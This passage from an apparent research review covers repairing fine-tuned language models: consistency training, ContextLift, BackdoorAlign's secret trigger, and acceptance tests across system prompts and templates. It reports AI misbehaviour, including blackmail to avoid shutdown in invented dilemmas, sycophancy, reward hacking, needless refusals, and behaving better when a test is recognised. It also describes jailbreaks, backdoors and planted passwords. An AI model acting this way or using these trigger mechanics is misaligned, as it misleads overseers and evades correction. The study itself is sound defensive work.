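Gautam and colleagues used BCT on models that had learned to misbehave under an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that described the bad behaviour. They had first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with this prompt on reckless advice about extreme sports. Without the prompt, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers restored it, 28.9% to 40.4% of the answers were misaligned.

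They then trained each model as follows:

1. Remove the inoculation prompt and sample 200 answers from the model.
2. Put the inoculation prompt back in front of each question, but keep the answer that the model gave without it.
3. Optionally, discard pairs with bad answers, which left about 126.
4. Fine-tune the model on the pairs for one epoch, meaning a single pass through the data.

This cut misalignment under the restored prompt by 96% to 100%, leaving at most about 1.6% of answers misaligned. The rate without the prompt stayed near zero. BCT also brought the average rate under the restored prompt to 2% or less for models trained on bad medical and financial advice.

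For comparison, the researchers trained the inoculated models for one epoch on 200 ordinary instructions, which only partly reduced the misalignment. More training alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But unlike the BCT pairs, the ordinary examples lacked the trigger and had answers that didn't come from the model itself. A better control would train the model on its own good answers without the trigger.

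In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) ran something close to that control on other models. Training models on their own answers, without pairing contexts, lowered emergent misalignment by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while BCT lowered it by 17.5. The two averages cover different sets of models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pairing accounts for most of BCT's effect.

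#### Prompts that the training did not include

A model could learn to behave well under the exact trigger and still misbehave under a paraphrase. Gautam and colleagues therefore tested 17 other system prompts. Some were generic, some paraphrased the inoculation prompt, and some evoked a persona without stating the bad behaviour.

After BCT, the extreme-sports models gave at most 3% misaligned answers under every paraphrase and persona prompt. The medical models gave at most 4% and the financial models at most 2% under every prompt except the strongest generic one, which described the assistant as malicious and evil.

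These results are averages over three models, with 160 answers per model for each prompt. A model that gave no misaligned answers in 160 could still have a true rate as high as about 2%, so the results are good evidence of a large reduction but can't rule out a low remaining rate of misaligned answers.

The exception is hard to interpret because Gautam and colleagues didn't include the original model among the five versions they compared. In the forum experiment described earlier, even an untrained Qwen model often misbehaved under a similar instruction to be evil. The misbehaviour that remained after BCT may be left over from the bad training, or the models may just be following the instruction.

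Gautam and colleagues also tested what makes the inoculation prompt a trigger by training control models with a prompt that named the subject, such as sports advice, without describing the bad behaviour. The paper reports that these models had a comparable gap between the two test conditions, and says this confirms that the description is what matters. But a similar gap with a neutral prompt seems to show that a trigger doesn't need to describe bad behaviour, and that an ordinary system prompt used during fine-tuning could become one too.

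### When the reference answers are bad

The main objection to consistency training is that it can spread bad behaviour as easily as good. Africa and Mani tested seven methods on 108 open models they had fine-tuned to misbehave in specific ways. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the misbehaviour rate for BCT and activation consistency training (ACT), which matches hidden states instead of answers. Each figure covers 20 runs.

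| Trained misbehaviour | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' wrong answers to mathematics problems. With ACT, 18 of the 20 runs got worse, which is a clear increase. With BCT, 13 of 20 got worse, which could be chance. Africa and Mani explain the increase by noting that the models were already sycophantic without any cue before consistency training, so they supplied bad reference answers.

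They also ran StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Because a score near zero can hardly fall, the size of the average increase is more worrying than the number of runs that increased. However, ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so consistency itself may not be the cause.

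The choice of reference would matter when repairing Llama 2. After an attack under SELF and a ROPD repair under RAW, the model still answered 35.6% of harmful requests under SELF. If the defender used the model's unfiltered SELF answers as the reference, over a third of the training pairs would teach it to comply. If the ROPD repair had been done under SELF instead, only 2.4% of the pairs would do so.

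Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that training could make a model "consistently *unsafe*", and they kept only requests that the model had refused in the reference context. This kind of filter removes harmful training examples but can't supply missing refusals. In the Llama 2 example with a 35.6% failure rate, it would discard about 249 of 700 requests, the ones where the model most needs training. A defender who still has the original model could take the missing refusals from it instead.

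The experiment with inoculated models provides little evidence about how well filtering works. Filtered and unfiltered pairs gave similar results, as we would expect when almost none of the reference answers were misaligned. A proper test of the filter would need a model that often misbehaves in the reference context.

Good reference answers can also teach the wrong general lesson. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train a Gemma 3 model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, which almost eliminated its signs of frustration. They then gave it questions followed by biographical facts about a violent historical figure, which can lead a model to adopt that person's views. Its safety score was 48.0 out of 100, down from 77.8 before the training. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to cooperate under pressure, including pressure to play a role.

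The paper contradicts itself about how this training affected refusals. The main text says the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. An appendix says the refusal rate rose from 49% to 87%, which would be a large improvement. Until the researchers correct one of them, the result isn't evidence for or against consistency training.

### Consistency training on harmful requests

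Several teams have applied consistency training to *jailbreaks*, in which an attacker wraps a harmful request in text meant to get around the model's refusals. The direct request is the reference context, and the jailbreak is the other context. Irpan and colleagues took direct requests from HarmBench, a dataset of harmful requests, and generated several jailbreak versions of each. They kept the cases where the model refused the direct request but answered the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak with the same refusal it had given to the direct request.

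On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The cost was more refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Averaged over two test sets for each measure, the results were:

| Method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
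| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Irpan and colleagues chose difficult harmless requests, so these figures overstate how many unnecessary refusals ordinary users would see. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. For a repaired SQL model, the task examples might serve the same purpose.

Gautam and colleagues had much less success with BCT against jailbreaks. Across five smaller models, the average attack success rate on ClearHarm was 35% before training and 36% after. They selected training cases by the same rule as Irpan and colleagues but had far fewer, 65 to 175 different requests per model. Irpan and colleagues also tried several learning rates and picked the best. The poor result may come from the amount of data or the training settings, but it shows that BCT doesn't always work on harmful requests.

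Matching the model's attention patterns instead of its answers worked better for some of these models and badly for one. It lowered the rate of harmful answers from 49% to 24% for the larger Gemma 3 model, but raised it from 6% to 27% for a small Qwen3 model that had refused almost everything.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses another version, in which the teacher receives the direct request and the student receives the jailbreak. Training uses 100 harmful requests, and testing uses 100 different ones. ROPD gives the teacher and the student the same template, but it would need only a small change to work in the same way. The teacher could receive the request under SELF while the student receives it under RAW.

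All these experiments began with models that still refused direct requests. An attacked model often complies with them, so a defender would have to repair it in one format first and then extend the repair to others.

### Adding safe examples during fine-tuning

A firm that does its own training on a suspicious dataset can act earlier, by mixing safe examples into the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared this with several other defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, aiming to prevent emergent misalignment without stopping the model from learning its task.

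One alternative was a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the original model's. It prevented emergent misalignment well but made it hard to learn tasks that need very different behaviour from the original. The penalty also uses only the training prompts, so it constrains the model's behaviour in other contexts only indirectly. Inoculation prompting worked well in a model with 32 billion weights and less well in one with 7 billion. Adding randomly chosen safe examples didn't interfere with learning, but it reduced misalignment only moderately and made more answers incoherent.

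The best method overall was to choose the safe examples more carefully. Kaczér and colleagues scored each example $d$ by

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{safe}}(d)}{L_{\text{safe}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss of an aligned model on the example's answer, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that stops very small losses from dominating. If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 and the misaligned ones average 1.5, the score is close to 0.5 for a small $\varepsilon$. If they average 1.1, it is close to 0.1. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model finds much more natural than a misaligned one does.

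Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals. The researchers removed them because they made the model answer general questions incoherently. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to prevent emergent misalignment, but a firm that wants to keep its model's refusals would probably need those examples.

#### ContextLift

Training on generic safe examples can still leave the model misaligned when a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data. Mai and Kaczér designed ContextLift to break the spurious correlation between that context and bad answers by adding examples that pair the context with good answers.

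The method uses a simple text rule, so no model has to write or label anything. The rule finds prompts in the fine-tuning data that begin by describing a situation, and copies the sentences before the first request. It then adds them to the prompts of ordinary safe examples and leaves the answers unchanged. In one example, a sentence about alarming security alerts on a laptop comes before a question about a cartoon character's Instagram account. The combined prompts often make little sense, but they give the model the same context without the bad advice.

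Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. They added safe examples equal to 20% of the data, and half of these were copies with a context sentence attached. They tested the models on general questions preceded by a sentence about the user's situation. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, including results for versions that changed what the copies contained.

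| Safe examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Generic examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Generic examples and exact copies | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Generic examples and copies with everyday contexts | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| ContextLift | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Every version with added examples used the same number of them. Exact copies did no better than generic data, so repetition doesn't explain the improvement. Copies with contexts from everyday conversations, unrelated to the bad advice, gave 73% to 83% of ContextLift's improvement over exact copies. Most of the benefit therefore comes from showing the model good answers after some description of a situation, and matching that description to the subject of the bad advice adds the rest.

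This is encouraging for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's template. If the same pattern held for templates, safe examples in a variety of them might help even if none used the attacker's. But a sentence about the user's life is a very different kind of context from a set of chat markers, so the pattern needs to be tested separately for templates.

Over 90% of the remaining misaligned answers were to three ambiguous questions out of the eight, such as one in which the user says they are bored. In most of these answers, the model responded to the context sentence and gave the kind of bad advice it had learned. On prompts that couldn't reasonably be read as asking for such advice, the misalignment rates were 2.5%, 3.3% and 10.6%.

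ContextLift also worked when bad advice made up only 10% of the original data. It lowered the rates to 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1%, compared with 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3% with generic safe examples. On four harmless tasks, it scored at most 1.3 points below plain fine-tuning.

However, it can't repair a model that has already finished training, and it doesn't cover triggers in the system prompt or the output format unless the fine-tuning prompts contain them. The rule copies sentences only from users' messages, so it would miss a special chat template. A firm that can see the dataset could extend the rule to copy system prompts and markers too, but a firm that bought a ready-made adapter would have no dataset to copy from.

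Mai and Kaczér wanted the model to keep its narrow behaviour, and the ContextLift models still gave misaligned answers 92.9% to 98.6% of the time when asked directly for security, legal or medical advice. That goal does not suit the harmful-request setting, because the SQL attack's data also train the model to comply with harmful requests, and a repair that preserved this compliance would defeat the purpose. The safe examples would have to include refusals of harmful requests, in the same format as the attack. Bakman and colleagues found that good answers from the affected subject work better than general safety data, which supports this approach.

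### Training on reasons

Targeted examples can also fail to generalise if they are too similar to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions in invented ethical dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, with responses that avoided the harmful action. The average rate of harmful actions across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using an extra system prompt that encouraged careful ethical reasoning, and trained on those responses without that prompt. The new responses more often explained why the harmful action was wrong, and the rate fell to about 3%.

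This has the same structure as BCT, because the model gives a good answer under one prompt and learns to give it under another. Kutasov and colleagues also report that a ruthless system prompt, which makes misbehaviour more likely, helped more when they placed it before good responses in training. Gautam and colleagues did something similar with the inoculation prompt.

With more data, training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate to about 1%. But according to the researchers, such training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice matched the test result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained this way also had the best audit score for overall misbehaviour among the models compared.

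In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma instead of the model, so this dataset differed from the first in more than its reasoning. We therefore can't tell from the audit results whether the reasoning alone made the difference. The quality of the answers clearly mattered on the original test. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%.

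This suggests that a repair should add refusals that explain what is wrong with a request, instead of many copies of one short sentence. A reason such as the danger to another person applies under any template, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether a model would still use it when the template changes.

Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions more often when the scenario in its prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training was partly tied to the Claude character, and that under another name it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI.

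In another experiment, the researchers added longer and more varied system prompts to safety training conversations, most of which had originally had no system prompt or a brief one. Some of the new prompts included justifications for the harmful request. The researchers also added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need, but kept the users' messages the same. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the ethical dilemmas. This is the most direct evidence from a commercial developer that varied prompts help safety training generalise, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the system prompts from that of the tools.

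### What nobody has tried on repaired models

The methods have had different tests, and only ROPD's covered a model that someone had first trained to answer harmful requests.

| Method | When it applies | Harmful requests in the reported tests | Repaired model under a new chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT and ACT | After training | Yes, mostly as jailbreaks | No |
| Selected safe examples | During fine-tuning | No | No |
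| ContextLift | During fine-tuning | No | No |
| Training on reasons | During safety training | No, ethical dilemmas and broader audits | No |
| ROPD | After an attack | Yes | Yes, after training under one template |

The simplest experiment would split ROPD's repair data between the RAW and SELF templates without increasing the total. If the model then refused about as well under each template as models repaired under that template alone, defenders could avoid most of the mismatch problem with almost no extra work. The SQL examples should also use both templates, since several repairs damaged SQL skill under templates not used in the repair.

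A second experiment would apply BCT to a model that ROPD had repaired under SELF. The researchers would collect the model's refusals under SELF, discard any harmful answers, and train it to give the same refusals under RAW. The 250 harmful requests used in the paper's standard repair would provide more pairs than Gautam and colleagues needed.

BCT could make the model safer than the original, because it would train the model to match the repaired model's much lower ASR under SELF. ROPD trains it to reproduce the original's behaviour, including its weaker refusals under RAW. Researchers should give the original model the same training, to see whether the attack left anything that makes the repaired model harder to fix. They should also keep at least one template out of the training data, because good results under RAW and SELF alone could mean that the model has only learned to behave safely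 in two formats instead of one.

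## Acceptance tests and control of the system prompt

Nobody has shown that a repair holds in every format, so a firm has to choose which formats to include in its acceptance test. The choice depends mainly on who can change the system prompt after deployment.

### Who can change the prompt

Gong and colleagues compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which stay on the provider's servers. An attacker with an open model can rewrite the system prompt, fine-tune the weights or edit them directly. With a closed model, the attacker can't change the preset system prompt or choose the training method, and can fine-tune only by uploading data to the provider's service.

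This comparison leaves out developers who build products on a hosted model. They write system prompts but don't have the weights. OpenAI gives developers' instructions a separate role, the developer message, which ranks below OpenAI's system message and above the user's message. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API) can run it without a system prompt.

| Who | System prompt | Chat template | Weights |
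|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted chatbot | Can't change it | Can't change it | No access |
| Developer using a hosted model | Writes it, sometimes below the provider's own instructions | Usually can't change it | Fine-tuning through the provider, if offered |
| Holder of downloaded weights | Full control | Full control | Full control |

For a hosted chatbot, a repair that works only under the deployed prompt may be enough. If a firm served ROPD's repaired Llama 2 this way, only its low attack success rate under SELF would matter, because users couldn't remove the chat markers. The test should still include user messages with cues from the training data, since a mention of fishing triggered misbehaviour in one of the earlier experiments. The firm would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the system prompt.

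Developers using a hosted model keep the template but write very different system prompts. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of changing the system prompt on original models, using 50 harmful questions. Llama 2 answered one question harmfully without a system prompt and none under its default prompt or three adversarial ones. Mistral's attack success rate rose from 64% without a system prompt to 90% under the worst adversarial prompt. A repaired model could react differently from both, because the attack may have tied harmful behaviour to system prompts that have no effect on the original model.

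A prompt-dependent repair fails once people can download the weights, since they can use any format they like. Even a perfect repair wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who could fine-tune the model again. For downloadable models, a repair that holds across prompts mainly protects good-faith users who use formats the defender didn't foresee.

### Tying safety to a secret prompt

*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces BackdoorAlign, a method that deliberately makes safety depend on a system prompt. It plants a trigger, as a backdoor attack does, but the trigger produces refusals instead of bad behaviour.

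This defense is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads training data, which may contain harmful examples. The provider adds 11 examples of harmful requests being refused, one for each category of harm, and puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of the system prompt in each. The provider then trains the model on all the data together. Once the model is in use, the provider puts the same string in front of every conversation.

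The table shows the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after an attack with 100 harmful examples. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, so these rates can't be compared with those from the ROPD experiments.

| Model | With the secret prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 3.27 |
| Attacked, no defence | – | 94.91 |
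| Attacked, with 11 ordinary safety examples | 33.09 | 34.91 |
| Attacked, with BackdoorAlign | 3.64 | 26.18 |

The string did almost nothing for a model that hadn't trained with it, so its effect comes from the training. BackdoorAlign prevented nearly all the harm the attack would have added when the string was present, and about 75% when it was absent. The 75% is slightly more than ordinary safety examples achieved, though part of the difference may be variation between training runs.

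BackdoorAlign worked less well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the ASR was 14.91% with the defence and 75.64% without it. The original model's was 5.45%.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack, with 1,000 SQL examples and 100 harmful ones. BackdoorAlign lowered the ASR from 55.64% to 6.91%, while the SQL score fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. They also tested a Llama 2 trained only on SQL, a control that Guo and colleagues' experiments lack. Its ASR was 8.73%, compared with 3.27% for the original model. Clean SQL training may therefore weaken refusals a little, though some of the additional "successful" answers may just be SQL queries, which count as successful because they contain no refusal phrase.

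The method works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning and controls every prompt. Anyone who obtained the weights could leave out the string and get the 26.18% rate. The string also has to stay secret from customers who upload data, because someone who knew it could put it in front of harmful examples and break its link to refusals. This is partly why Wang and colleagues chose random tokens over a sentence that a customer might guess. Keeping the string secret from people who only chat with the model matters less, since they can't remove it even if they know it.

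### System prompts as a safety measure in 2026

Some companies rely partly on ordinary system prompts for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for harmful requests both for the model on the API with no system prompt and for the claude.ai chatbot with a near-final version of its production prompt.

| Measure | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
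|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations, child safety | 86% | 99% |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations, suicide and self-harm | 69% | 90% |

The rate of harmful responses to single requests was 60% lower on claude.ai than through the API. Needless refusals were about five times as common on claude.ai, though still rare. The system prompt may not explain all of this, because the API results combine runs with extended thinking on and off, while on claude.ai it is always on.

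Before release, Anthropic updated the claude.ai prompt to correct weaknesses in conversations about self-harm, and it encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards. It did something similar with the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and writes that changes to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with those models' problems in self-harm and child safety, and that it is working on these problems in training for future releases. These repairs depend on the system prompt, which is reasonable for claude.ai, where Anthropic controls it, but API developers get the weaker behaviour unless they write their own safeguards.

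A developer's system prompt can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reports that the claude.ai prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless.

These product prompts can be public, unlike BackdoorAlign's string, and the programmer Simon Willison has compared successive versions. A company can also change safeguards outside the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Test results therefore apply to a model together with its prompt and safeguards.

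OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that testing can miss failures that depend on context. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It argues only that the expected harm is low for severe misalignment that depends on context, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

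### A test for repaired models

For a repaired model, a better acceptance test than a single rate under the repair template would look like this:

| Part of the test | What to include |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The same set in every condition |
| System prompts | None, the default, the one planned for deployment, ordinary business prompts, prompts that resemble the training data, and hostile prompts |
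| Templates | The repair template, a minimal one, and at least one that the repair didn't use |
| Models | Original, attacked and repaired |
| Other measures | Task skill, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful |
| Training runs | Several repairs with different random seeds |

The evaluator should test every system prompt under every template, because the two may interact. Lyu and colleagues tested Meta's safety prompt only inside the chat template, so we can't tell whether it works without the chat markers. If a template has no system role, the evaluator should put the system prompt in the same place every time, such as at the start of the user's message.

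Testers can calculate the excess ASR and the share repaired in every cell if they also run the original and attacked models there. A firm that serves the model only through a fixed prompt could leave out the minimal template, but one that releases the weights should include every template.

Eight system prompts and three templates make 24 cells. Sending 700 requests to each of three models in every cell produces 50,400 answers, and four more repaired models with different seeds would add 67,200. A firm with less computing power could screen all the cells with 100 requests each, then use the full set only in the worst ones.

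#### Averages and worst cells

A model can have a low average over cells and still fail in one of them. Soft-SFT's excess ASR on Llama 2 was about 9 points on average across the three templates, but 18 points under RAW. Adding more templates where the model behaved well would have lowered the average without making the model safer under RAW. The average is still useful for estimating harm in ordinary use if the cells are weighted by how often people will use those prompts, but an attacker will look for the worst cell.

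The ASR measured in the worst cell is biased upward, because the evaluator picks that cell after seeing the results. Suppose the true ASR is 5% in all 24 cells. With 700 requests per cell, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and the highest of 24 independent measurements would be about 6.6% on average. Testing the worst cell again with new requests removes this bias.

Individual requests can also behave differently from the average. When Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data, average misalignment under the coding prompt rose steadily. But on some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and this pattern held across six training runs at three of the shares. An evaluator should therefore also publish results for each request, or at least for each category of harm.

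#### Skill and needless refusals

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so the test also needs to include harmless requests. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on both kinds of request, and reports that it handles unsafe requests better and refuses unnecessarily less often.

The evaluator should also measure task skill in every cell. Several repairs damaged the SQL skill only under templates that weren't used in the repair. A system prompt can also lower performance without any training. In Gong and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 2 got 68.5% of general questions right without a system prompt, 63.5% with its default prompt and 58.2% with one of the adversarial prompts. Without the original model's score under the same prompt, an evaluator could mistake such a drop for damage from the repair.

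### What a perfect score allows

Suppose a repaired model gives no harmful answers to 700 requests. If its true rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{700}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{700} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/700} \approx 0.43\%$$

The model could therefore still give harmful answers to about one in 234 harmful requests, or roughly 4,300 in a million. To lower the upper limit on this rate to 0.1%, the evaluator would need to test about 3,000 requests without a failure.

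The calculation assumes that the requests are independent samples of what users will ask. Many test requests are variations on the same few subjects, so 700 of them may provide less information than 700 independent requests would. The limit also applies only to the prompt format used in the test.

### How many system prompts are enough?

The same reasoning applies to system prompts. Suppose 1% of plausible system prompts bring the harm back, and an evaluator draws $n$ of them at random. The chance of including at least one is $1 - 0.99^n$. For this to be 95%,

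$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

so the evaluator needs 299 prompts, or about 300. With the eight prompts in the example above, the chance would be under 8%. If only one prompt in 1,000 brings the harm back, the evaluator needs about 3,000.

The test prompts have to be drawn independently, so 300 rewordings of one prompt don't qualify. A company that hosts models for developers could randomly sample its customers' prompts. A firm without such a collection has to write its own, and will probably leave out the kinds of prompt that nobody there has thought of.

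An evaluator who tests a bad prompt will detect the problem only if at least one of the collected answers is harmful. If the prompt produces harmful answers at rate $r$ and the evaluator collects $m$ answers per prompt, the chance of seeing at least one is $1-(1-r)^m$. For a strong trigger with $r = 20\%$, ten answers per prompt give an 89% chance, and the number of prompts needed rises from 299 to about 334. For a weak trigger with $r = 0.41\%$, the rate that remained in the repaired GPT-4o, even 100 answers per prompt give only a 34% chance, and the evaluator would need about 890 prompts, or 89,000 answers.

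Testing many system prompts with a few answers each is usually more efficient than testing a few prompts with many answers each. However, a single harmful answer is informative only if the original model almost never gives one. That is usually true in tests for emergent misalignment but not in tests of refusals. For refusals, an evaluator could instead send 50 requests under each system prompt, compare the results with the original model's, and retest the prompts where the difference is largest.

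#### Why more prompts can't prove safety

If all 300 prompts turn out safe, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar prompts are bad. More testing lowers that limit, but never to zero. If a service's customers have written 10,000 system prompts, nearly 100 of them could still be bad at that limit.

The limit also doesn't apply when someone chooses the prompt deliberately. A planted password may be one of more possible strings than anyone could test, so a random sample will almost certainly miss it. Wolf and colleagues proved that, for any model that meets their theorem's assumptions, there is a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour.

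Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic scored 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 as showing test awareness that shaped one of the model's choices. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, adding more prompts that look like tests won't reveal the problem.

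### Directing the search

Random prompts help estimate how often harm will occur in ordinary use. To find rare triggers, an evaluator needs some idea of where to look, and the training data are the best guide. A single prompt that resembled insecure code exposed the harmful behavior of GPT-4o models trained partly on such code, while hundreds of random prompts might have revealed little.

A firm that has the dataset could list the features the harmful examples share, such as a system prompt, output format or subject, and write test prompts with each feature. If it has only an adapter, it at least knows which task the adapter was supposed to teach. The firm could also rank candidate prompts by how similar the model's internal states are to its states on the suspected training data.

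#### SURF

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SURF, a tool that automates part of this search. It looks for prompts that trigger a behaviour where it doesn't belong, such as a refusal of a harmless request. Such errors can arise because developers assemble training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, which can create spurious correlations between a prompt's style and the behaviour.

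SURF starts from a list of *attributes*, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from the training data of Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all of it. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random.
2. Have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them.
3. Send the prompt to the model under test.
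4. Have a judge model score the answer from 0 to 100 for the unwanted behaviour.
5. Keep the highest-scoring prompts, and make their attributes more likely in the next round.

In the last step, the weight of an attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j \,:\, a \in A_j} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. Suppose there are three kept prompts. One combines formal vocabulary with a question about code and scores 90, another combines formal vocabulary with Russian and scores 80, and the last is about cars and scores 20. Formal vocabulary then has a weight of 170 out of a total of 360, so the next round draws it 47% of the time. A typical round tries 360 prompts, and Murray and colleagues ran about 15 searches in parallel so that they would find different failures.

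The researchers tested six commercial models from late 2025. In the search for prompts that cause needless refusals, all 75 final prompts caused them in four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often users would see the problem. When the researchers reworded the top prompts 20 times and took 100 answers to each version, the failure rate was usually still in the tens of percent.

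A second tool, TURF, works back from a failure to the training data. It finds the training responses most similar to the bad answer and counts the attributes their prompts share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. TURF traced this to coding datasets with unusually formal prompts. One of them contained 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the training data.

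Murray and colleagues also confirmed one such link by retraining. About 250 examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventors, but it also rejected true claims in the same format. Retraining without those examples, or with added examples of true claims, reduced the error. This agrees with the earlier argument that counterexamples break a spurious correlation.

Some of the links involved only format. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples without changing their content. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B barely changed. They also found that a system prompt can suppress some of these behaviours, so testing with only one system prompt might miss them.

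#### Adapting the search to repaired models

SURF has so far searched for misplaced behaviours in single exchanges by varying the user's message. To test a repaired model, an evaluator could keep the harmful requests fixed and use SURF to generate system prompts instead. The attributes would come from the suspicious dataset, and the score would be the excess ASR.

The search can combine only the attributes it starts with. If the dataset contains a planted password and the extraction step describes it only as "an unusual string", SURF would probably never write the exact password. The evaluator would need to copy rare strings from the data into the test prompts. A firm that received only an adapter can't do this, so a clean result from SURF would give it weaker evidence.
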